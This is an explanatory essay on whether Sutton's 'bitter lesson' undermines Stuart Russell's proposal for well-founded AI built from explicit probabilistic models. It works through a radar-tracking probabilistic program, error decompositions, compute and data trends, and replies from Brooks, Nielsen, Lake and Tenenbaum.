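# The bitter lesson as an objection to AI built from hand-specified models

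## What the objection says and which designs it is aimed at

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, argues that over seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods have repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers had built their own knowledge. General methods assume little about the task and improve with more computation. This thesis, known as the bitter lesson, has since become an objection to a family of proposals for safe AI, which would build systems from explicit models whose parts people chose and understand. According to the objection, such systems will always be less capable than systems that learn nearly everything from data. The clearest target is the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who calls his goal "well-founded" AI.

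### What Sutton claims

Sutton describes a cycle in which researchers start by building their knowledge of a domain into a program. This helps in the short term and is satisfying, but progress eventually levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Then someone with the opposite approach overtakes them by scaling up search (trying many possible moves or answers) or learning (adjusting the program using data or experience). He finds this cycle in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and attributes it to the falling cost of computation, which favours methods that can use more of it. He concedes that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice, time spent on one is time not spent on the other. The losing systems in his history are hand-structured designs, meaning that people chose their main parts, variables or rules based on what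 they knew of the domain. He argues that researchers should build in only the methods a machine uses to make discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

### What Russell proposes

Stuart Russell calls an AI system well-founded if people can rigorously understand how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He gave this definition for the *Community Perspective* of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports his work through a fellowship. The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, defines the term more technically. A well-founded system is built on a "decomposable semantic substrate", such as a body of logical or probabilistic knowledge, and its designers can derive the properties of the whole from well-defined components and how they fit together. The system is decomposable because it can be separated into pieces, and semantic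 because each piece stands for something definite, such as the position of an aircraft or the chance that a sensor fails. Russell told the senators that most AI used to be like this, much as aeronautics and electronics are, and that researchers could usually predict whether a change to the design would improve it. He said this ended with deep learning, which trains very large neural networks whose inner workings nobody can explain.

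Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* describes a research plan that combines probabilistic programming, a theory of how to compose an intelligent agent from components, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Schmidt Sciences presents the plan as an "alternative bet" to deep learning. Probabilistic programming is central because Russell thinks a general-purpose system must know things and be able to reason with what it knows. He told Schmidt Sciences that he wants to show the approach to be "both powerful and safe", so he is not proposing to give up performance for safety. The bitter lesson casts doubt on whether the approach can be powerful.

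### A probabilistic program, worked through

A probabilistic program describes how data could have arisen through a series of random choices, and a computer can then use it to infer the likely causes of the data. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), van de Meent, Paige and colleagues explain that such a program looks like ordinary code with two extra instructions, one that draws a value at random and one that fixes a value to match an observation.

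Radar tracking is among the examples in Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015). Each turn of the radar dish yields a set of unlabelled blips. Some aircraft leave no blip, and some blips have no aircraft behind them. In its smallest form, a program for this problem needs four lines:

1. Choose the number of aircraft: one or two, with probability 0.5 each.
2. For each aircraft, put a blip on the screen with probability 0.9.
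3. With probability 0.1, add one false blip.
4. Report the number of blips.

When it runs forwards, the program makes up radar screens. Now suppose that an operator sees two blips and wants to know how many aircraft are out there. Only three courses of events could have produced them:

| Aircraft present | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | The radar detected it and added a false blip | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
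| Two | The radar detected both and added nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Two | The radar detected one, missed the other and added a false blip | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.018 |

The probability of the observation under a given hypothesis is that hypothesis's *likelihood*. It is 0.09 for one aircraft and 0.729 + 0.018 = 0.747 for two. The *prior* is the probability that the model gave each hypothesis before anybody looked at the screen, here 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total over all hypotheses. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

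P(two aircraft | two blips) = (0.5 × 0.747) ÷ (0.5 × 0.747 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.89

*Inference* is the name for this whole step, from observed data to the probabilities of their hidden causes.

A person wrote the four lines of the model, including the numbers, and the machine did the inference. Anyone who distrusts the answer can dispute the line that sets the radar's miss rate at one aircraft in ten. The machine can also use the same four lines to answer new questions from the operator. For example, given a single blip, the probability that there are two aircraft is about 0.17. People don't have to supply every number. As Russell points out for models of this type, a program can treat the detection rate as another unknown, give it a prior and estimate it from data. But people do supply the form of the model, which here is the assumption that aircraft cause blips and that a few blips are false.

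The arithmetic gets harder in the full radar problem, where aircraft appear and disappear in unknown numbers and exact inference is provably intractable. Programs therefore approximate, usually by moving at random among possible explanations and spending more time on the probable ones.

### Neural networks and what they assume

Van de Meent and colleagues compare the two approaches on Captchas, the pictures of distorted letters that websites use to block automated visitors. The neural network approach is to collect a very large number of Captchas, label each by hand, and train a network to convert the pictures to text. The probabilistic programmer instead writes a program that draws Captchas in the same style, then uses inference to find which letters could have produced a given picture. The result is a posterior over strings, which divides its probability between a B and an R when noise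 makes them impossible to tell apart.

Russell described a neural network to the senators as a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to these parameters, each meant to improve the circuit's performance on a body of data. Training is end-to-end when one such process covers everything from raw input to final output, so nobody specifies the steps in between. Such systems are therefore black boxes, and engineers can print out every parameter but cannot say what most of them mean.

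Networks also have built-in assumptions. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others before it has seen any data, and no learner can generalise without it. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution. They apply the same small filter at every place in an image, which builds in the assumption that a shape looks the same wherever it appears. Inductive bias can also be much less visible. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shape what AI systems learn, describes a result from the theory of Bayesian inference that, for certain classes of model, a learner can favour a simple, less accurate model over a more complex, accurate one. The dispute between Sutton's side and Russell's is therefore about how much to build in, and of what kind, rather than whether to build anything in.

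The danger in building in a lot is *misspecification*. A misspecified model has assumptions that exclude the truth, so some error remains however much data it gets. The aircraft program allows for only one or two aircraft. If three fly past and the radar detects them all, the program can explain the three blips only as two aircraft and a false blip, so it reports two aircraft with probability 1. Further radar sweeps cannot change the answer to three. All models are misspecified to some extent. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a model as a stand-in for the real system, like the mouse in a drug trial, which is not a human but is often close enough. Misspecification would account for the plateau in Sutton's cycle, because a strong and roughly correct assumption greatly reduces the data needed early on, but its errors later limit further improvement.

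### The four premises

As an argument against well-founded AI, the objection needs more than Sutton's history. It has four premises:

1. General methods have repeatedly overtaken systems with built-in human knowledge.
2. They did so because they turn growing computation into performance, and this will continue.
3. Well-founded AI depends on built-in knowledge of the kind that lost.
4. People will not use a design that lags in capability where it matters.

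If all four are true, the best system made from explicit models will perform worse than the best general system on the same task, this capability gap will not close, and people will give the important work to the general system even though it is opaque. Work on well-founded AI might produce good theorems and some useful tools, but it would do little about the systems that worry Russell.

Many people find this persuasive. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay on why it is hard to make AI do what people intend, says that those at the forefront of the field have absorbed the lesson. Companies interested in safety are eager for their methods to be consistent with it. Goodfire, for example, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and proposes to use that knowledge to guide training, an approach it calls *intentional design*.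 It says it does not want to write networks by hand or put human rules of thumb into them, and it believes that this puts it "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson".

The premises can fail separately, and they need different evidence. We can check case by case whether general methods have overtaken built-in knowledge. That they will continue to do so is a forecast, which could be wrong even if the history is right. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review that treats scale against structure as an open debate, cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of neural networks that compute the forces between atoms. Some of these networks had a physical symmetry built in, so that when a molecule is rotated, the computed forces rotate with it. They kept their advantage over the others as scale grew, although Sutton's pattern suggests it should have faded. But this is a single domain, and the built-in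 assumption is exactly true there, which is the case for little of what people know about language or traffic.

The objection depends heavily on the words "of the kind that lost" in premise 3. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a system closely related to Russell's designs. The system uses grammar rules to turn sentences into logic, then reasons over the result with a network of probabilities. The paper acknowledges that it "sits squarely on the side Sutton warns against". It accepts Sutton's history but disputes his diagnosis. It argues that formal representations of meaning supported real inference and consistency checks, but were held back by annotation, because the people who label sentences are slow, expensive and inconsistent. If this is right, what lost was a dependence on human labour, and an explicit model that needed less of it might do better.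 One could go further and have general methods write the models, so that people would only have to read them.

Sutton's own examples also make the category of hand-specified models less clear-cut. By his account, statistical systems that used hidden Markov models won the speech recognition contest of the 1970s. A hidden Markov model is an explicit probabilistic model in which a sequence of unseen states produces the recorded sounds. It contained far less knowledge about words and the vocal tract than its rivals did, so he counts its win as a victory for computation. Still, the example shows that a system can use an explicit probabilistic model and benefit from more computation.

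Premise 4 is a claim about people and institutions, so benchmarks won't settle it. An air traffic authority might prefer a somewhat weaker system that it can inspect, while a company racing its competitors might not. The choice presumably depends on how large the capability gap is and who is allowed to refuse the stronger system.

None of the premises is about safety. A critic can accept that Russell's approach would achieve all the safety he hopes for, including proofs of good behaviour, and still maintain that the resulting system would be too weak for anybody to want. If the objection fails and well-founded systems turn out to be as capable as any others, their safety will still need a separate argument, since a model that people can read line by line may assign certainty to something false, as the aircraft program did with three planes overhead.

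## The case that methods which use more computation win

The first two premises of the objection come from Sutton, who links them through the falling price of computation. He says general methods win ultimately because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He extends it to a continuing exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. Most researchers have nevertheless worked as if their programs would always have the same amount of computation, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve them.

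### How researchers come to build in too much

Assuming that the available computation stays constant does little harm over a single project. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a student who spends four years on a thesis has four times as much computation at the end as at the start, and a clever idea about the domain can easily help more than that. Over twenty years the same trend multiplies computation by about 1,000. Sutton thinks the extra computation outweighs such ideas much sooner, after slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

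Sutton states the cycle described earlier as four observations: (1) researchers build knowledge into their systems, (2) this helps at first, (3) progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge even inhibits it, and (4) search and learning at scale overtake this approach.

The third observation contains two claims, that progress levels off and that built-in knowledge inhibits it. The second is stronger. Progress may level off simply because the knowledge has no more to contribute, but if the knowledge inhibits progress, the system would be better without it. Sutton's reason is that human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to use more computation. For instance, a game program that checks hundreds of hand-written rules at every position has time to look at fewer positions. He also mentions a psychological reason, which is that people who have spent years on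 one approach are slow to drop it.

Sutton thinks search and learning are the only two classes of method that scale without any obvious limit. A search program with twice the computation can examine twice as many possibilities. A learning program can use extra computation to make more adjustments on more examples, and if it learns by playing against itself, it can also produce the examples. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they relied on general principles alone, and called systems full of human knowledge "strong". He thinks the weak methods have "totally won".

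Sutton ends the essay by advising researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He argues that these belong to the outside world, so a machine should discover them for itself. Russell's designs break this rule. The radar program described earlier begins by choosing the number of aircraft, so it assumes separate objects before it receives any radar data.

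### Why an early lead can turn into a deficit

Sutton gives little explanation of why methods that build in human knowledge should do well at first but fall behind later. Statistical learning theory offers one by dividing a learner's avoidable error into parts. *Approximation error* comes from misspecification, and no amount of data removes it. *Estimation error* comes from having too few examples to find the best setting. A hand-structured design leaves little to learn from data, so its estimation error is small, but its approximation error may be large. A general method usually has lower approximation error but higher estimation error.

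Consider an invented example in which n is the number of training examples:

- error of the hand-structured design = 0.08 + 1/√n
- error of the general method = 10/√n

The terms with √n are estimation errors. They halve each time the data quadruple, a common rate when a learner has to average out random noise. The general method's estimation error is ten times as large because it has more to learn. The 0.08 is the approximation error of the hand-structured design. The general method has no approximation error here, which makes it look better than it would in practice, because real neural networks make assumptions too.

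| Training examples | Hand-structured design | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 12,700 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.081 | 0.01 |

With 100 examples, the general method is clearly the worse choice. The two errors are equal when √n = 9 ÷ 0.08 = 112.5, or n ≈ 12,700. With a million examples, the hand-structured design has eight times the error of the general method, and more data could reduce its error by no more than 0.001. This reproduces the plateau Sutton describes without assuming anything about researchers' psychology.

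People can improve their model while the data are growing. If they halve its approximation error to 0.04, the crossover point moves to about 50,600 examples, four times as many as before. To stay ahead for good, they would therefore have to halve the error every time the data quadruple. Sutton's history implies that they don't manage this for long. The first corrections to a model fix its worst faults, and each later correction tends to take more work and reduce the error less.

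To account for computation, Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet add a third part to the error, *optimisation error*, which arises when a learner stops before it has found the best setting that its data would support. With large datasets, the limit is often computing time rather than examples. Suppose that a budget pays for processing 1,000 examples by either method. The general method then has an error of 0.32 and the hand-structured design 0.11, even if a million more examples are available. If computation becomes a hundred times cheaper, the same budget covers 100,000 examples, and the general method's error falls to 0.03 and the hand-structured design's to 0.08. The lower price has taken the field past the crossover point without any new ideas.

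All this depends on the approximation error of 0.08. If the structure that people built in is exactly right, that error is zero, and the comparison is between 1/√n and 10/√n. The general method then always has ten times the error with the same amount of data, and it needs a hundred times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

Physics has such cases. In notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer, who applies machine learning to particle physics. Cranmer says that ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless for simulations in lattice field theory, but that the problem becomes workable once the network has to respect the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of the AI company DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. The networks for atomic forces mentioned earlier,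 which kept their advantage as scale grew, are consistent with this view.

So Sutton's list of things to leave out looks too broad. It includes symmetries, which can be exactly true, and objects, a rougher notion that suits aircraft better than clouds or crowds. An assumption can also be nearly right for one kind of data and badly wrong for another. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025), a doctoral thesis on efficient computer vision, gives the example of locality, the assumption that a pixel's neighbours help predict its value. It holds for most photographs but fails for QR codes, where black squares change abruptly to white. How fast a hand-structured design loses its lead therefore depends on how badly its assumptions fit the data it is used on, which its designers seldom know in advance.

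### What correct knowledge is worth as data grow

Even a correct structure may stop mattering in practice. In the example with no approximation error, the gap between the two methods falls from 0.9 at a hundred examples to 0.009 at a million. Davies and Sankar (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *The value of conceptual knowledge*. They use "conceptual knowledge" to mean knowing how unknown quantities relate to each other before anyone has measured them.

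Their leading example is a farmer with two fertilisers of unknown effect and enough resources for a single trial. If he knows nothing about how fertilisers work, he can at best learn about one of them or about an arbitrary mixture. If he knows that both supply nitrogen, and that most of their effect comes from it, he can apply both at once, measure the effect of the nitrogen, and learn a good deal about each fertiliser.

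The size of the benefit depends on the correlation between the two effects, written ρ. Let σ² be the farmer's initial uncertainty about each effect, measured as a variance, and let σᵤ² be the variance of the random noise in a trial. The average reduction in uncertainty from the best single trial is

(1 + ρ)²σ⁴ ÷ 2((1 + ρ)σ² + σᵤ²)

for the farmer who knows about nitrogen. The farmer who doesn't know about it proceeds as if ρ were zero. With ρ = 0.8 and both variances equal to 1, the informed farmer removes 58% of his uncertainty, against 25% for the other. If each of them could run a hundred trials, the same model gives 98.1% and 98.0%.

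Davies and Sankar prove four theorems about the general case, with any number of unknowns and trials:

1. Conceptual knowledge is worth more when a few common factors explain most of the variation, and worth nothing when all factors matter equally.
2. As data increase, its value first rises and then falls, and it approaches zero as the data become unlimited.
3. Knowing more concepts never makes a person worse off, but beyond some number the extra ones add nothing, because an optimal set of trials would ignore them.
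4. Someone who knows more concepts needs no more data to reach a given accuracy, and often needs less.

In the second theorem, the benefit of knowing what to ask rises at first with the number of measurements, because even a well-chosen question gets a poor answer when there are very few. As measurements increase further, data begin to substitute for concepts.

The second theorem supports Sutton's side, with two qualifications. First, Davies and Sankar assume that the farmer's concepts are correct, so the value of his knowledge falls to zero but never below it. Their theorems can therefore show built-in knowledge becoming superfluous but not becoming a handicap, which takes an error like the 0.08. Second, the value disappears only if the farmer can take every kind of measurement that matters. A farmer who always applies the two fertilisers in equal amounts learns their combined effect very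 precisely but never learns how they differ. More data of the same sort will not help him, though a theory might.

### Cheaper computation and bigger budgets

Premise 2 of the objection includes a forecast that growth in computation will keep improving performance. The amount of computation a laboratory can buy is its budget divided by the price per unit. If computation grows a hundredfold while the price falls to a tenth, the laboratory is spending ten times as much. Sutton's essay is about the price, but an early 2026 article on the economics site Econlib attributes much of the recent pace of AI progress to the budget. It suggests that people underestimated this progress partly because they did not foresee how much money investors would put in. The author compares this to the Manhattan Project, which people doubted because it seemed too expensive rather than physically impossible.

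When the price of computation falls, it stays lower for everyone, including people who run probabilistic programs. Larger budgets, the other source of growth, have to come from investors who expect a return, and the size of the economy limits them. The Econlib article projected that private AI investment in the United States would pass $100 billion a year. Two tenfold increases from that level would bring it to $10 trillion, about a third of the country's annual output.

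Estimates of how far the price of computation will fall vary widely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it was published, in *A Better Lesson*. He cited computer architects who thought that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. He added that since about 2006, faster chips have needed more power, which limits what a robot or a car can carry. Nielsen also expects Moore's law to slow, but he guesses that computation per unit of cost may still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, thanks to specialised hardware, chips stacked in three dimensions and any remaining improvements in manufacturing.

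These expectations are hard to reconcile. Over thirty years, doubling every twenty years yields less than a threefold gain, while a millionfold gain requires doubling every eighteen months. That is slightly faster than Moore's law at its peak, which is in tension with Nielsen's own belief that the law is fading. Brooks was too pessimistic about money, however. He warned that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and university departments, and called this unsustainable. Universities did fall behind, but companies paid for the training.

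A reader who commented on the Econlib article cited the research group Epoch AI for the view that scaling at the recent rate seems feasible through 2030. But Sutton's argument is about decades, and over decades the price of computation matters more, because budgets can't keep multiplying.

The Econlib article describes a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which scale adds known points to a landscape of possible tasks. As the points get denser, the average gap between them shrinks and average quality rises, but errors remain in the gaps. Users run into those gaps more often than they would expect from the average. If a line has one gap of length 1 and another of length 9, the average gap is 5, but a random point on the line falls in the long gap nine times out of ten. Gans's model is theoretical and doesn't contradict Sutton's claim about average performance, but it shows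 how a system could keep improving on benchmarks and still make errors that surprise the people who rely on it.

### Whether the data will run out

A general method needs data as well as computation. In the invented example, it matches the hand-structured design at about 12,700 training examples. If only 5,000 exist, its error stays at 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the hand-structured design, however cheap computation becomes.

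Large language models, networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, have drawn on the largest store of data that people have produced. Sutton told Patel that they scale with computation "up to the limits of the Internet" and wondered whether they would reach those limits and lose to systems that get their data in another way. The Econlib article also lists data among the constraints on further scaling. Another reader commented beneath it that language was the easy case, with trillions of documents to train on, and that data about businesses and the economy are sparse and unreliable.

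Models could get around the limit by generating their own training data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with Sutton and his former student, reports that the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake". They cite what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. A simulator can only return what its makers or its own training have put into it.

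Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check an answer there without observing the world. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewarded them for correct solutions. Sutton accepted that these systems have something like a goal, but said that mathematics resembles planning because it works out the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience. The evidence for premise 2 is uneven on this point. More computation produces more data where a machine can test its own answers, but in medicine or traffic somebody still has to collect observations, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

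Sutton's solution is an agent that acts, observes the result and learns from it continually. He complains that today's language models don't change when something unexpected happens to them. A probabilistic program is closer to what he wants in this respect, because it uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities with every observation. But it updates them only within the form that people gave it, which is why the radar program could never discover a third aircraft.

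### Whether human knowledge left or only moved

Brooks thinks Sutton has missed much of the human work in modern AI. For example, people built convolution into vision networks, and Brooks says that making a network learn it from scratch would increase the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. His second example is colour. A network for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and they can judge the colour of a surface under changing light. Researchers could teach this to a network by collecting and labelling enough images, but Brooks argues that they would be building in knowledge through the labels just as surely as if they had programmed it. He calls denying this "sleight of hand".

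He also notes that people choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and design special chips to run the result cheaply. He therefore proposes a different lesson, that one should count everything a solution requires, including all the ingenuity. The Econlib article adds a more recent example, in which developers use human ratings of language models' outputs to teach the models which responses are helpful and safe.

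Sutton has since conceded more of this than his essay suggests. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, makes a network generalise well to new situations. He said that when modern systems do generalise, it is because researchers experimented until they found a design that did. If so, growth in computation explains only part of the progress, and premise 2 overstates its role.

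Brooks's argument supports Russell less than it seems to. The human ingenuity Brooks describes went into the systems that won, but not in the form that well-founded AI needs, which is knowledge that people can find, read and correct in the finished system. Somebody who designs a network's layers or labels a million photographs contributes human knowledge, but afterwards nobody can point to the part of the network that represents a stop sign.

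Nielsen mainly asks what Sutton means by "ultimately". It could mean five years, twenty or a hundred, and a person choosing a method today needs to know which. No general answer exists, because the crossover point in the error calculation depends on the hand-structured design. In the example it is at n = (9 ÷ b)², where b is the design's approximation error, so a design with a tenth of that error keeps its lead for a hundred times as much data. Estimating when the crossover will happen requires estimates of b and of how fast usable data and computation are growing. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that the self-taught game programs of the late 2010s would have lost badly to the chess computer Deep Blue if somebody had tried their method in 1997.

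Nielsen also asks why the history covers only certain tasks. Nobody produces an operating system or a pocket calculator by training a network to behave like one, and in factoring large integers, mathematical understanding has produced far more progress than faster hardware has. He thinks that excluding such problems from AI defines it as whatever explicit methods do badly. A better answer to his question is that people can state the rules of arithmetic exactly, so a calculator has no approximation error for a general method to reduce. Sutton's lesson then applies to problems for which nobody can write down the right rules. That is narrower than Sutton's own claim, but it still covers most of what people want from AI, including a large part of what Russell would have to model.

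Nielsen treats the lesson as a heuristic. He thinks that hybrids of knowledge and computation often beat either alone, and that one has to find out case by case. He also criticizes people who share Russell's tastes. He thinks their attachment to understanding things from first principles leads them to confuse the way they would enjoy solving a problem with the best way to solve it.

### Sutton on language models

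Patel asked Sutton whether large language models are the greatest success of the bitter lesson, as most people believe, and Sutton would not confirm it. He said that language models clearly use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn from what people wrote, and more human text makes them better. Sutton saw this as the early part of the cycle he had described, when adding human knowledge helps and feels good. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. Anna Rogers (2026) calls this reliance on human text the "human knowledge loophole" in the bitter lesson for language models.

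Patel suggested a compromise in which a language model supplies a good starting point and the agent then learns from experience. Sutton rejected it. He agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. His explanation, which he admitted was speculative, was that people become locked into the approach. He also objected that prior knowledge must be a guess at some truth that later evidence can check. A language model imitates what a person would say, and in his view it gets no feedback in an ordinary conversation on whether it said the right thing. Patel replied that a model predicts the next word and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, and that predicting it is different from predicting what the world will do in response.

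Sutton's position has hardened since then. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that in June 2026 he argued that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. When he announced Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. According to Sequoia Capital, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the company's aim as an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. That is the power a human brain uses, and Brooks had cited the same figure to argue that Sutton's approach was impractical.

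Whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson depends on what counts as building in human knowledge. Nobody chose the variables inside a language model, so it is a general method by the definitions used here. By Sutton's stricter standard, though, it relies heavily on human knowledge, because people wrote its training data. That standard does little to help Russell's case, because if language models contain too much human knowledge to last, a system whose variables and rules people chose contains far more.

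Sutton and Russell disagree less about whether an agent should have an explicit model of the world. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Sutton, lists world models, planning and high-level knowledge among what AI needs. Such an agent would predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly, much as Russell's would. Sutton insists that the agent must learn the model and keep revising it but, unlike Russell, does not require that people be able to read it.

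Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold once machines can do AI research. At present, computation grows exponentially and the number of skilled people does not, which is why methods that depend on human effort fall behind. If machines could design a system for each domain, the supply of such work would grow with computation too, and hand-crafted solutions might make sense again. Sutton doubted that the scenario was coherent, since anyone with such machines would already have solved the problem. But he called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of seventy years, and said that it need not apply to the next seventy.

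## The case for building AI from explicit probabilistic models

Sutton argues from the history of AI, while Stuart Russell argues that a general-purpose system would have to know things and reason with what it knows. Other researchers have reached similar views to Russell's by studying how children learn or how scientists make predictions. They think a good model of the world would make a machine more capable and easier to understand.

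### Inventing something that has no examples

Russell's main example is LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory. It sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and detects the tiny change in their lengths when a gravitational wave passes. According to Schmidt Sciences' summary of his argument, an AI system would have to know physics to invent LIGO, and that knowledge does not come from seeing billions of gravitational-wave observatories. When physicists designed LIGO, nobody had detected a gravitational wave, so they had no successful observatory to copy. They relied on relativity and optics, which earlier scientists had worked out for other purposes.

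Russell used the example again in his testimony to the US Senate, which his research centre at Berkeley published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He said there was "not even the beginning of an idea" of how large language models could do something similar.

The argument is strong against systems that learn a task only from examples of that task. It is weaker against language models, which are also trained on other sources of knowledge, such as physics textbooks. The hard part for them would be using that physics to design an instrument that nobody has described. The argument also doesn't show what form the knowledge should take. LIGO's designers held much of their knowledge in their brains, which nobody can read, although they shared it through equations that anyone could check.

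In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonatan Drori and Rana Adhikari published *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which is close to a test of the objection. Their program searched a huge space of possible detector layouts and scored them with a physics simulator. It found designs that, in simulation, clearly outperform the best ones people had proposed. Both sides can cite this result, because large-scale search found layouts that experts had missed, as Sutton would expect, but it needed an explicit, human-written model of the physics.

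Russell argues more broadly that learning should be cumulative. In the abstract of a conference talk, he describes knowledge as a product of learning that becomes an input to further learning (Russell, 2020). His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, illustrates this with a traveller to Brazil. She hears the first Brazilian she meets speak Portuguese and concludes that Brazilians speak Portuguese. She also learns that his name is Fernando, but doesn't conclude that all Brazilians are called Fernando. She has one example of each, but generalises only about the language because she already knows that people in the same country usually share a language but not a name.

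In a probabilistic model, this kind of background knowledge goes into the prior, and the posterior from one set of data can serve as the prior for the next. Russell thinks this idea is especially powerful when the model can also express what logic can, though he said in 2020 that cumulative learning still needed much more work.

### Short models of a world with things in it

Russell's technical argument is that a good language makes models short, and short models are easier to learn. In *Unifying Logic and Probability* he compares the length of the rules of chess in three formal languages. They take about one page in first-order logic, which can state a rule for any piece on any square. They take about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for every combination of piece, square and move. They take about 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton, which lists every possible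 state of the game separately.

This is an argument about capability, since a short model has a small estimation error. The model also has to be true, and chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact.

Russell also wants models that can represent uncertainty about which objects exist. The older Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables and their probabilistic dependencies, fix the list of variables in advance. In an *open-universe* model, the number of objects is unknown, and the program infers it from the data. Such a model would let the radar program recognise a third aircraft, which it could not do before.

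To repair it, someone has to rewrite the first line. Suppose that the number of aircraft now follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, which gives at least a small probability to every whole number. The radar still detects each aircraft with probability 0.9, and adds one false blip with probability 0.1. Given three blips, the new program gives these answers:

| Number of aircraft | Posterior probability |
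|---|---|
| Two | 0.17 |
| Three | 0.72 |
| Four | 0.11 |
| Five or more | under 0.01 |

The program now infers three aircraft instead of two, and it reports uncertainty about that answer. Russell says that similarly small changes can handle aircraft that fly in formation, take off or land. His models can also infer an object that produces no observations of its own, as astronomers inferred Neptune from the motion of Uranus.

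Misspecification is therefore a weaker objection to explicit models than it first seemed. A program can leave much more unspecified than the original radar program did, and when people get something wrong, they can often find the line of code responsible. But somebody still has to notice the error, and the repaired radar program still assumes that separate aircraft cause the blips.

### What children bring to learning

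Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and two colleagues make a psychological case for models in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They distinguish recognising patterns from building models that explain what one sees. They argue that people build such models, and that this is why a child can learn a new concept from very few examples.

Lake and Tenenbaum use the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind had trained a neural network on about 924 hours of play, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for two hours. The network scored less than a tenth of what the person did. Later networks came close to the human score, but with far more practice than a person needs. Lake and Tenenbaum add that people can change their goal without relearning the game. Someone who knows Frostbite can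 immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to finish each level at the last moment, because they understand what their actions cause.

Lake and Tenenbaum think people manage this because they start with some basic knowledge. Two-month-old infants expect objects to persist, hold together and not pass through each other. They soon treat other people as agents with goals. Children can then explain new situations by recombining concepts they already have. Tenenbaum represents such knowledge as probabilistic programs, and his colleagues at MIT are working to make these programs run at a larger scale.

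This conflicts with Sutton's advice, since he lists objects and agents among the things to leave out. Sutton could answer that evolution is itself a long search, so even the infant's knowledge came from a general method. Lake and Tenenbaum do not insist that these ideas are innate, only that they are present early and help with later learning. But they have a practical point, because evolution took a very long time and engineers may not want to repeat it if they can write down some of its results.

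Training on large amounts of text may offer another way to get that starting knowledge. A language model is trained on far more words than any child hears, but afterwards it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Lake himself has shown that a network can learn one of the abilities he called for in his 2017 paper. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), he and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary type of network on many small artificial language tasks. It learned to combine new words in new ways about as well as people did. Lake and Baroni chose the tasks carefully, but they did not program the rules for combining words.

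The evidence from children supports giving a learner useful structure early on, but it less strongly supports the idea that people should write this structure by hand or that it must be readable.

### Acting outside the data

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton's essay within weeks in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*. According to the summary in *Marvel, Stanford & CMU NLP Playlists, Voynich, Bitter Lesson Vol. 2* (Ruder, 2019), Welling thinks a learner needs little inductive bias when it has enough data, but benefits from it when data are sparse. He also thinks that generative models carry over better to new domains.

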